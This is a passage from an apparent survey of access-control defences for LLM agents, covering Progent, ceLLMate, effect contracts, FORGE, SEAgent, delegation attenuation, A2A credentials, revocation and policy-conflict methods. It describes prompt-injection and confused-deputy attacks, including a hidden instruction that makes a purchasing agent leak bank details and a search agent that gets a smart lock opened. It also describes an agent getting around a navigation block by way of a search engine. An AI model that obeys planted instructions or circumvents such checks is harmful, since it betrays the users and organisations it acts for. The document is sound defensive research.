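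Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data agents read. On AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and Slack, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo or when the rules for ASB were written by hand. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Claude Sonnet 4 was already much harder to attack on AgentDojo, where 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

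The main tests also approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. This makes the low rates more impressive, but it also means that the attacks failed because the policy model mostly avoided proposing harmful rules, not because the comparison of policies stopped them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. Requiring approval stops this from happening silently, but a person can still approve a bad update. On AgentDojo only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewing them properly seems feasible.

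Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only tool calls that the task requires. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that trick the agent into booking a different, legitimate hotel. Booking a hotel was the task, so a rule that allowed the task would also have allowed the attack.

### Checks in the application, browser or operating system

Rules like Progent's only work if a tool's name and arguments show what the call will do. An agent that uses a web browser may only have tools such as `click(246, 1023)`, and a click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, tried to keep a browser agent away from the site Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to it, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

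The ceLLMate system checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites. An agent can click through Amazon's checkout in different ways, but placing an order always sends a request to a particular address. The website's developers publish a list, called an agent sitemap, that maps such requests to named actions like `PlaceOrder`. A policy can then allow `PlaceOrder` only if the order total is at most $50.

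The order request does not contain the total, so ceLLMate copies it from the checkout page. That copy may be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, so ceLLMate slows the agent's actions to give the page time to update. In tests on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, policies enforced this way blocked the attacks and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%.

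Checks can also run in the operating system. Zhou and Zhang describe two such systems, AgentBound and ZTAC. AgentBound confines the processes of MCP servers. ZTAC identifies the exact object a request refers to and verifies, when the object is used, that the operation reaches that object. Such controls cover actions that never pass through the agent's tool interface.

| Level | What the rules can limit | Example | Main weakness |
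|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Tools and their arguments | Progent | Misses actions that bypass the tool interface |
| Application | Resources behind a call, such as one month of a calendar | AC4A | Developers must write and maintain the translation |
| Browser | Requests to websites | ceLLMate | Needs an accurate sitemap, and other extensions can interfere |
| Operating system or network | Processes, files and connections | AgentBound | Often too coarse to tell one business action from another |

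A firewall can block an agent from reaching a shop's website, but it can't easily allow a $40 order and refuse a $60 one. Meng and colleagues note that building the check into the browser itself would give the strongest control over web requests. They chose an extension because building the check in requires a modified browser or the vendor's cooperation. A company can combine checks at different levels, using broad restrictions to block side routes and a finer check on the route that remains.

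### Effect contracts

These checks all depend on a correct description of what a call does. Wei and Xiong make this description a formal part of AGAC and call it an effect contract, an idea they take from Zhou and Zhang. The contract κ(c) for a call c lists every effect the call could have, including effects on third parties. The operator of the service, or an auditor it authorises, signs it.

For the diverted payment, the contract would list spending $2,400 from the purchasing budget on a payment to the attacker's account. If the payment service also sends transaction details to an analytics company, the contract must list that disclosure too. The enforcement point allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C, meaning that every effect in the contract is also in C, the set of effects in the grant. It refuses any call that has no contract.

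A contract may list effects that never happen. This makes the check stricter than necessary, so it may block useful work, but it does not let anything harmful through. A contract is dangerous when it leaves out a real effect.

Wei and Xiong prove a soundness result from two assumptions:

- **Contracts are complete.** For every call, Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c), where Effects(c) is what the call actually does.
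- **Checking is complete.** Every effect passes through an enforcement point that applies the test κ(c) ⊆ C.

Then every effect that occurs is in C. To see why, take any effect e that occurs. Some call c produced it, so e ∈ κ(c) by the first assumption. By the second, an enforcement point allowed c, so κ(c) ⊆ C. Therefore e ∈ C.

The proof makes no assumption about the model, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The two assumptions it does make are hard to meet. For an outside service, a contract must be pieced together from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and Wei and Xiong accept that nobody can prove such a contract complete. The result also concerns sets of effects, which do not count repetitions. Paying the same invoice twice produces no effect outside C, so preventing that takes a separate control.

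### Alice or Bob

In Wei and Xiong's expenses example, a receipt contains an instruction to copy Bob in on a summary, but the grant allows the assistant to send it only to the user's manager, Alice. The enforcement point can refuse because the effect contract for an email to Bob lists a disclosure to Bob, which is not in C.

This works only if the contract takes the arguments into account. If the mail service's contract stated only that `mail.send` can disclose information to anyone, every email would fail the test, including the one to Alice, so the system would be safe but unable to do its job.

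The receipt cannot add Bob to the grant, whatever its wording. Grants and contracts carry digital signatures, and the enforcement point treats everything else as data. It would reject even a perfect imitation of a grant inside a receipt, because the imitation would lack a valid signature. Text can influence which calls the assistant attempts, but each call still has to pass the same test.

However, text can still influence any choice that the grant leaves open. If the user had allowed the summary to go to either Alice or Bob, the receipt could lead the assistant to choose Bob, and the enforcement point would allow the email. To limit this, AGAC assigns each source a role based on its origin. The HR directory counts as evidence and may determine who the manager is, but a receipt counts only as data and may not determine the recipient.

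Even a grant with no open choices does not guarantee a good result. Wei and Xiong note that planted text can still affect which permitted actions the agent takes, in what order, and whether it finishes. Planted text could presumably also lead the assistant to send a misleading summary to the correct recipient.

### Checks that remember earlier actions

Some harm comes from combinations of actions that are each permitted. An agent that may read confidential files and email outsiders can leak the files by doing one after the other, and a system that checks each call separately will allow both. Meng and colleagues give a simpler case, in which an agent with a $50 limit per order checks out two carts of $49 each. ceLLMate can count earlier requests, so the policy can allow only one such order.

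FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards. One of its rules reads, in simplified form:

**Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)**

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so a summary of a summary of an untrusted document is still tainted. HasSecret works the same way for sensitive data. The rule blocks an email to an outsider only if the email's history includes both untrusted text and sensitive data. SEAgent, a related system, also looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of interactions.

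A check based on history also avoids the main problem with Noyan's rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, which blocked tasks that needed only one permission from a pair. The check refuses the second action only if the agent has already performed the first.

FORGE can still be too strict, because it assumes that whatever a model writes depends on everything in its input. It does this because nobody can tell which parts the model ignored. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to an agent that already had a defensive prompt cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE's assumption probably explains some of that drop.

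### Bounded Agents: six checks on every request

Muruaga's system uses a simpler form of history. It sorts actions into types, such as reading or sending externally, and keeps a list of types that may not occur together in one session. A gateway outside the model applies six checks, and a request has to pass all of them:

1. **Identity.** The request comes from a verified principal.
2. **Scope and history.** The action type, resource and class of data are within the agent's permissions. The action does not complete a forbidden combination, and enough of the session's budget remains.
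3. **Context.** The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse an authorisation from another session.
4. **Approval.** The system scores the action for irreversibility, potential damage and sensitivity of the data. Above a threshold, the action needs a single-use approval tied to its exact arguments.
5. **Evidence.** The log is available to record the action. If it is not, the gateway refuses.
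6. **Intent.** The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

A forbidden combination can be a pair of actions or a longer sequence. For example, an agent might read a confidential document, copy it into a new file and send that file to a colleague's account without performing any forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one pair that each such outcome requires, and if the gateway handles requests one at a time. Some tasks need both actions in a forbidden pair. If the user's declared task authorises both, the system lifts that restriction for the session, and the guarantee no longer covers it.

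The evaluation had 3,154 instances:

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%, direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| ASB | 400 | Disruptive attacks fell from 100% to 0%, stealthy ones from 100% to 30% |
| AgentDojo with attack calls inserted | 609 | Data theft fell to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| AgentDojo, completion of users' tasks | 949 | Down 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
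| Chains of delegation | 99 | All as expected |
| Attacks designed by Muruaga | 43 | 23 of 24 attack variants blocked; the other 19 were legitimate requests |

The total is therefore not a count of attacks stopped. The 949 instances measure usefulness, and the two AgentDojo tests draw on the same tasks. For InjecAgent and ASB, Muruaga used no live agent and tested whether the rules would refuse a prepared attack call. The attack success rate without the rules was therefore 100% by construction. In the AgentDojo security test, the software inserted the attack call after the agent's first legitimate call. This test is demanding because the model has no chance to refuse the attack.

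Most of the attacks that got through on InjecAgent needed only one permitted action. The six checks cover types of action and resources but do not validate every argument, so a payment of the right kind to the wrong account could pass. A Progent rule on the account number would catch it. The history check also depends on its list of pairs being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate for data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also get around this check by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the history resets each session.

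The checks are fast. On an idle laptop, 99% of decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, not counting the network or the model. The larger drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that had failed only the approval check. With the simulated approver, the drop ranged from zero on travel tasks to 13 points on Slack tasks.

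Muruaga also ran an earlier version of Progent with hand-written policies on the same AgentDojo tasks. Both systems stopped every attack, and agents completed 1.6 percentage points more of the tasks with Progent. These results therefore give no evidence that remembering earlier actions works better than good rules about each call's arguments. Remembering earlier actions should help more against attacks in which every call looks harmless on its own, but testing this requires a harder benchmark than AgentDojo.

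### Where checking fails

The simplest way for a check to fail is for an action to bypass it. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, can run as a proxy, which lets a user protect an existing agent without changing its code. But the proxy cannot check calls to the agent's built-in tools, because those calls do not pass through it. Progent also has a version that developers install inside the agent's software, which does cover built-in tools.

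Wrong descriptions are harder to notice. Suppose a tool that converts invoices to text starts sending copies to an outside company. Its name and arguments stay the same, so a check based on the old contract keeps allowing it. Wei and Xiong tie each contract to a version of the service, and the enforcement point rejects the contract if the service reports a different version. This works when the operator discloses the update, but not when the operator conceals it or an attacker steals the key that signs the contracts. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete sitemap leaves the user with roughly the protection they had before installing ceLLMate.

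A third weakness is that the service may accept requests from anyone, which lets an attacker contact it directly and bypass the agent's enforcement point. The figure Wei and Xiong cite for MCP servers without authentication comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They reviewed 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were MCP servers.

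| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's customer database, which was meant to be internal. Anyone who connected to it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

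Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested, but this result needs more caution. They could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, and they had to leave out 316 with strict enterprise access controls, so the 119 are likely to be less well protected than OAuth servers in general. The team found 325 flaws in total, and 96.6% of the servers had a flaw in the automatic registration itself.

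*Exposed by Design* (2026), a separate study, found that 380 of the 414 MCP servers it tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This figure is not comparable with the 40.55% because it includes servers protected by fixed tokens or keys. The study also found 687 tools, across a pool of 640 servers, that offered to run operating-system commands without any authentication. An attacker who can reach one of these tools can run commands on its server without involving an agent, so no rule about what agents may do would prevent the attack.

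## Passing authority from one agent to another

The checks described so far compare an agent's request with that agent's own permissions. But an agent that cannot do something itself may be able to ask another agent that can.

### A forbidden result from two permitted actions

The Purchaser role cannot read suppliers' bank details, but the Payer role can. Suppose a dishonest supplier's product description contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier a rival's account number. The purchasing agent tries to follow the instruction but cannot look up the number, so it asks the payments agent, saying it needs the number to settle a query about an order. The payments agent sends the number, and the purchasing agent forwards it to the dishonest supplier.

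Each agent passes its role check because RBAC tests only the roles active in the session that makes the request. The payments agent looks up the bank details in its own session, and its Payer role permits this. The purchasing agent sends the message to the supplier, which its Purchaser role permits. The test doesn't cover who asked for the lookup or why. The company has also maintained separation of duty, since no agent holds both roles, yet the two agents together have done what a holder of both roles could do. Tighter roles would not help much, because each agent needs its permission for ordinary work.

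### How SEAgent defines privilege escalation

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, treat this as a form of privilege escalation, the general term for gaining powers that one should not have. They model an agent system as a set of agents, tools, users and searchable databases. Information reaches an agent as a user's query, a tool's result or text from a database. The agent responds with invocations, which are either tool calls or messages to other agents. For a query q, let T_q be the smallest set of invocations that would fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges when it makes an invocation τ such that

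**τ ∉ T_q**

Because messages count as invocations, the purchasing agent has already escalated when it asks for the account number. The definition is strict, since a harmless but unnecessary search would also count. It is also not something software can test directly, because nobody knows T_q in advance. It is more useful for working out where attacks can come from, and Ji and colleagues derive five routes:

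- A malicious user puts the instruction in a query.
- A tool returns a result that contains it.
- An attacker plants it in a database that the agent searches.
- Another agent sends it in a message, which makes the receiving agent a confused deputy.
- An untrusted agent calls a tool that the task does not need.

Researchers demonstrated the confused deputy attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to each other. A user installs a third-party web browser that comes with a search agent. Hidden instructions tell this agent to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent has no access to the unlocking tool, but the smart lock agent does, and it unlocks the door when asked. The attack also worked when an honest search agent read planted text, and the researchers reproduced it on two other frameworks.

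### SEAgent's graph and rules

The researchers' defence, SEAgent, records each user, agent, tool call and database as a node in a graph, with arrows for the information that passes between them. Every node except the user carries labels:

| Node | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on (local, external or physical things), the kind of action, its sensitivity, and the integrity and privacy of its results |
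| Agent | Integrity: trusted or unfiltered |
| Database | Integrity and privacy |

A rule names a path through the graph and sets conditions on the labels along it. The rule against confused deputies reads, in simplified form:

**Deny if agent A → … → tool B, where A is unfiltered and B's sensitivity is not low**

In the smart lock attack, the path runs from the search agent to the smart lock agent to the unlocking tool. The search agent is unfiltered and the tool is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call. A rule can also make SEAgent ask the user instead of blocking the call. SEAgent checks rules from most to least specific and applies the first match.

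This rule would not stop the theft of the account number, because the company built its purchasing agent itself and would presumably label it as trusted. Another of SEAgent's rules blocks an email if its history includes a tool that returned sensitive personal data. The company could adapt it to block messages to suppliers after a lookup of bank details. The purchasing agent would still see the number but could not send it to a supplier.

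SEAgent clears the graph after each round of conversation because old connections would trigger false alarms. When a new query needs earlier entries, a memory component restores them along with their connections, so that planted text from an earlier round can still be traced to its origin.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart. The figures are attack success rates, with ranges across types of harm:

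| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in tool results | 7.19% to 46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in databases | 49.67% to 80.00% | 3.27% to 54.55% | 0% |

SEAgent raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks that needed one or two tools. On tasks that needed three or more, its false alarm rate was 5.13%, which represents only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, but anyone can edit it, so the new label would reopen the route that the rule was meant to close. The purchasing agent would have the same problem whenever it read a price on a supplier's website and then placed an order.

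Each policy check took about 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. The memory component raised the average time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. In longer multi-agent tasks, the total time with SEAgent was about the same as without it for travel bookings (44 seconds against 46) and somewhat longer for mortgages (34 against 30).

These results provide little evidence about escalation between agents. All the attack success rates come from single-agent tests, and the only evidence for the confused deputy rule is the smart lock case. The multi-agent tests measured speed and task success with labelling and enforcement switched off, so it is unknown how many false alarms the rules would raise among cooperating agents. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, instead of denying it by default. Its labels are fixed, so an agent labelled as trusted keeps that label even after an attacker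 has misled it.

### The attenuation rule

SEAgent looks for bad requests in the history of a task. A different approach limits the authority that one agent can pass to another in the first place. In AGAC, the model by Wei and Xiong, an agent delegates by issuing a new grant, which has to satisfy an attenuation rule. If γ is the agent's own grant and γ′ the one it issues, then γ′ ≤ γ holds when all four of these conditions do:

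- **C′ ⊆ C:** the new grant allows no additional effects.
- **O ⊆ O′:** it keeps every requirement that must be met before release, and may add more.
- **X ⊆ X′:** it keeps every restriction on which sources may settle open details.
- **Δ′ ⇒ Δ:** whenever the new grant is valid, the original is valid too.

Suppose Dana asks the purchasing agent to buy paper, and it hands the price comparison to a research agent:

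| Component | Purchasing agent's grant | Research agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| C | Read paper prices and delivery terms; spend up to $2,400 on paper | Read paper prices |
| O | The approval agent has approved any order | The same, and the purchasing agent has checked the comparison |
| X | Only the supplier register may identify a supplier | The same |
| Δ | Valid until Friday, with one further delegation | Valid for one hour today, with no further delegation |

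The research agent's grant passes. It would fail if it also allowed the agent to read bank details, or if it lasted until Saturday.

Wei and Xiong prove by induction that a chain of such delegations can never exceed the first grant, γ₀, however long it gets:

1. The first grant satisfies γ₀ ≤ γ₀, since every set contains itself and every condition implies itself.
2. Suppose that after k delegations, γₖ ≤ γ₀. The next agent issues γₖ₊₁ with γₖ₊₁ ≤ γₖ.
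3. For effects, Cₖ₊₁ ⊆ Cₖ and Cₖ ⊆ C₀, so Cₖ₊₁ ⊆ C₀. For requirements, O₀ ⊆ Oₖ and Oₖ ⊆ Oₖ₊₁, so O₀ ⊆ Oₖ₊₁. The same argument works for X. For validity, Δₖ₊₁ implies Δₖ, which implies Δ₀.
4. Therefore γₖ₊₁ ≤ γ₀, and the result holds for every grant in the chain.

Enforcement points check each call's effect contract against the C of the grant presented. Because that C lies within C₀, no agent in the chain can get permission for an effect outside C₀.

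The mathematics is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting its assumptions. As in AGAC's soundness result, the proof bounds what actually happens only if every effect passes through an enforcement point that applies the right grant, and effect contracts are complete. Enforcement points must also verify each grant's signature, and the credential must carry the actual limits instead of a scope name. Even then, the rule only compares each new grant with its parent, so it does not stop two delegates from each spending the same $2,400. Preventing that requires a shared record of spending.

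Attenuation would prevent the theft of the account number if the payments agent answered requests using only the authority that came with them. The purchasing agent has no authority to read bank details, so it has none to pass on. But the payments agent's normal job is to do things that the purchasing agent may not do. The authority to do them has to come from someone who holds it, such as a finance manager who issues a grant to pay invoice 1047. The purchasing agent can then tell the payments agent that the invoice is ready, but its message adds nothing to the grant. If the payments agent uses the authority of its standing role whenever another agent asks for something, the proof doesn't apply.

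### Credentials that carry the limits

A service can enforce a limit on an agent's delegated authority only if it receives that limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a signed delegation token connects the two and states the scope and expiry of the agent's authority. In the paper's example, a text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent all the patient's records, including a video that the agent cannot process, and the physician overlooks the agent's warning that the diagnosis is incomplete. If the credential had stated the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

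OAuth can already produce a token that names both the user and the agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the agent sends the authorization server its own credential and the user's token, and the server returns a new token with the user in one field and the agent in another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with impersonation, in which the service sees only the user. Naming the parties does not limit the authority they pass on, so *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, requires services to validate the whole chain of delegation and forbids any step from granting more than the delegator holds.

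An attenuating token builds this restriction into the credential itself. AGAC uses a design based on macaroons, a type of token from 2014. Each token ends in a tag, and an agent that delegates adds a restriction, called a caveat, and computes a new tag:

**tagᵢ = HMAC(tagᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)**

HMAC is a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code, called a tag. It is easy to compute, but working back from the tag to the key is infeasible. The purchasing agent can use its own tag as the key to add the caveat "read paper prices only", then give the research agent the resulting tag. The research agent can add further caveats, but it cannot remove this one because it cannot recover the purchasing agent's tag. A service that holds the original key recomputes the sequence of tags and rejects the token if the final tags differ.

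That key can also create new tokens, so a company would not want to share it with other companies' services. Signatures avoid this problem because anyone can verify them with a public key. In the IETF draft *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), every link in the chain has a scope, a set of conditions, an expiry and a signature that ties it to the previous link. Another IETF draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), also requires that a link expire no later than its parent. A service can check such a chain without contacting a server.

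cA2A, a 2026 technical report by Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, adds attenuating credentials to A2A. According to Wei and Xiong, the team checked attenuation on 5,400 generated delegation chains. The system also rejected credentials that an agent tried to reuse within a chain, and links that an attacker had moved from one chain to another. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop, so a chain of five delegations would add roughly 1.1 milliseconds. That is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. Generated chains cannot show whether the limits people write in practice are any good, though, and Wei and Xiong note that cA2A does not tie the chain to the state of the task, such as how much of a budget remains.

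Zhou and Zhang point out that some systems let a model choose the first token's scope. Attenuation prevents later agents from widening that scope, but it does not correct a first scope that was too broad.

### What A2A's signed card leaves open

Without such additions, A2A offers much weaker protection. The signature on an agent's card guards against tampering, which could redirect requests to another address. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that software puts the card's contents into a standard order before signing them. AG2's *card signing* guide notes that the signature travels with the card, so a reader can still detect tampering after a registry has stored the card and passed it on.

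The signature proves that the holder of a particular key published these contents, but not that they are true. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that the skills on a card are text written by the agent's operator, with no mechanism for verifying them. An agent can therefore list "tax compliance checks" on a correctly signed card without being able to perform them.

The card does not limit delegated authority, which is also hard to trace. *A2ABreak* found that when agent A asks agent B for something and B asks agent C, A2A gives C no record of who started the request or which agents it passed through. The paper confirmed this with a machine-checked model of the protocol, so the weakness is in A2A's design and not only in careless implementations. If A's credential travels with the request, a compromised B can keep and reuse it for other purposes. *Authorization Propagation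 in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), which tested chains of agents experimentally, distinguishes authenticating the current request from establishing the authority it inherits. C may be able to verify that B sent the request without knowing whether A authorised it.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes the progress A2A's developers and others have made in filling these gaps. Current tools can enforce standing authority, such as general permission to use another agent's services. Authority tied to one task is still under design, partly because an A2A task does not specify the sender's intent.

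Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) propose SAGA, a system that controls which agents may contact each other. Each user registers their agents with a central service, the Provider, and sets a policy on who may contact them and for how long. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes how one agent contacts another. Agent B first asks the Provider for agent A's details and receives a one-time key if the policy allows contact. B uses the key with A to obtain an access token, which has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. When the token expires, B has to go back to the Provider. Syros and colleagues report minimal overhead and no loss of task performance with agents in different locations and on several models.

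A contact policy would stop the strange search agent from messaging the smart lock agent. It would still let the purchasing agent ask another agent for an account number, because the company wants the two to communicate. SAGA limits how often and for how long they can do this, but the content of a permitted request needs a separate check.

### Withdrawing authority from agents at work

Short-lived tokens expire on their own, but a company may need to withdraw authority sooner. This is easy when each agent gets its authority from one source, but harder when several agents delegate to the same specialist. Suppose the purchasing agent and the approval agent both delegate to a supplier checker, which looks up companies in public registers. The checker passes foreign documents to a translator that another company runs.

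If the company withdraws only the purchasing agent's delegation, should the checker stop? Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer no, because the approval agent still authorises it. They draw agents as nodes and delegations as arrows, starting from trusted roots such as the company. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path connects it to a root. If G is the graph and reach(G) is the set of agents that such paths reach, withdrawing delegation e should remove exactly

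**T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})**

These are the agents whose every path included e. In the example:

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agent → checker | None |
| Approval agent → checker | None |
| Both of the above | Checker and translator |
| Checker → translator | Translator |

The obvious alternatives stop too many agents or too few. Revoking the checker and everything below it would stop two agents in the first row that still have work to do. If the company revoked only agents in its own registry, it would miss the translator in the third row, which belongs to someone else. A system that works out each withdrawal in the third row separately and combines the answers gets "none" twice, so it leaves both agents running. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 batches of withdrawals.

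Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several sources of authority. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a delegation. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one organisation did so in 49.0%. In 320 cases, the agent at the end of the withdrawn delegation had another valid path to its authority. VERA preserved that authority in all 320 cases, while revoking everything below preserved it in none. VERA's rule defines the right answer, so its perfect score is expected. The other methods' scores are more informative, although the researchers designed most of these workflows and the 20 repetitions add little.

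An outside service cannot see the whole graph, so VERA sends evidence the service can check on its own. For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence includes a path of signed delegations. For each agent that loses authority, it includes a signed list of every delegation the agent had accepted, so that no one can hide a valid one. Checking the evidence took a median of 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000. A service runs this check once per update, not at every tool call.

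The rule that one valid path is enough does not suit every kind of authority. If two managers must both approve a delegation, losing either approval should end it, so VERA would need a different formula. Each permission also needs its own graph. If the approval agent's delegation lets the checker read tax records but not prices, the checker should lose its access to prices when the purchasing agent's delegation ends.

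VERA determines who should stop, but it leaves the delivery of that decision to other software. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the delay. If an agent makes v calls per second, services reuse an old decision for up to TTL seconds, and news of the withdrawal takes δ seconds to arrive, the agent can make up to

**v × (TTL + δ)**

calls after losing its authority. At two calls per second, with a TTL of 60 seconds and a delay of 5, that is 130 calls.

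Some of the agent's work may also be under way already. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) builds on VERA's rule for this case. An agent with another valid path may continue, but it must first switch to that path in a single step. The system then tracks down work that the agent sent out under the old authority and that could still take effect. What it can do about that work depends on how far it has got, as Zhou and Zhang explain. For a payment and the bank details behind it, the possibilities are roughly these:

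| State of the work | What withdrawal can achieve |
|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read the bank details | Block the read |
| The agent has a copy of them | Restrict how it uses or shares the copy |
| The agent has sent the payment request | Ask the bank to cancel; revoking the agent's credential does not do this |
| The request timed out and nobody knows the result | Block another attempt, and ask the bank what happened |
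| The supplier has the money, or an outsider has the details | Nothing through access control |

AGAC gives each grant a version number. When the issuer revokes a version, the system refuses new operations under it and tries to cancel those in progress. Because the system cannot reverse every effect, Wei and Xiong also classify effects by how easy they are to undo. An agent's standing authority may cover reading data and making changes that have a practical remedy. Payments, disclosures and physical actions such as unlocking a door need fresh approval from a person each time.

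## Settling rules that contradict each other

When one rule allows a request and another forbids it, the enforcement point can return only one decision, so the company needs a method for choosing which rule to follow. Two companies with identical rules but different methods can have agents that do quite different things.

### Where contradictions come from

Overlapping roles are one source of contradictions. Suppose the company gives every newly deployed agent a Probation role that forbids cancelling orders. A new purchasing agent also holds the Purchaser role, which allows it to cancel them. Each role makes sense alone, and they conflict only when one agent holds both.

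Rules can also contradict each other when a general ban has exceptions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that prohibits exporting any dataset. One of its projects lets members export a particular dataset, and a regulatory rule permits exports in response to a subpoena. A different authority wrote each rule, and a single request can match all three.

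A rule that forbids an action can conflict with a rule that requires it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may not send email but must message an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. Hospitals handle similar cases with break-the-glass rules, which let an emergency-room doctor open a patient's chart without being that patient's primary physician.

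An agent can also have a duty that it lacks permission to carry out. Suppose the company lets the purchasing agent place emergency orders on condition that it emails the finance manager afterwards, but the Purchaser role lets the agent message only suppliers. The agent can then place the order but cannot send the required email.

### One order under four methods

Suppose the compressor in the company's cold store breaks. The purchasing agent tries to order a new one for $2,000 from a supplier whose tax documents have lapsed. Three rules match the request:

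| Rule | Effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Allow orders of up to $6,000 | 1 |
| Finance | Forbid orders from suppliers whose tax documents have lapsed | 2 |
| Maintenance | Allow orders of up to $3,000 for emergency repairs | 3 |

Suppose the agent also tries to order $2,000 of paper from the same supplier. This request matches only the purchasing and finance rules. The company wants to allow the compressor order and refuse the paper order.

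| Method | Compressor | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides: any matching ban wins | Refused | Refused |
| Permit-overrides: any matching permission wins | Allowed | Allowed |
| First-applicable, in the order purchasing, finance, maintenance | Allowed | Allowed |
| First-applicable, in the order finance, maintenance, purchasing | Refused | Refused |
| First-applicable, in the order maintenance, finance, purchasing | Allowed | Refused |
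| Priority order: the matching rule with the highest number wins | Allowed | Refused |

Deny-overrides is the safest choice if the company wants finance's ban to be absolute, but it also blocks the maintenance exception. Permit-overrides makes the ban useless, because the purchasing rule already allows every small order. First-applicable gives the intended decisions only if the rules are in the right order, and an administrator who later adds a rule in the wrong place can change those decisions without editing any existing rule.

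Priority order works here, but the numbers don't include a reason why one rule should override another, and a department that wants its way can pick a higher number. The exception is also safe only if the company confirms from its own records, not from the agent, that the order is for an emergency repair.

Of the systems already described, Progent in effect uses deny-overrides, and SEAgent uses first-applicable with the most specific rules first.

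### XACML and Cedar

The names of the first three methods come from XACML, an access-policy language standardised by OASIS. XACML groups rules into policies and policies into larger sets, and each group specifies how to combine its members' answers. It has no standard method based on priority numbers, although users can define their own. Another standard method, only-one-applicable, returns an error if more than one policy applies to a request. This suits a company that wants to know about every overlap, but the agent cannot proceed until someone resolves it.

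Cedar, a policy language that AWS (Amazon's cloud business) uses for agents' tool calls, has a single fixed method:

1. If any matching rule forbids the request, refuse it.
2. Otherwise, if any matching rule permits the request, allow it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

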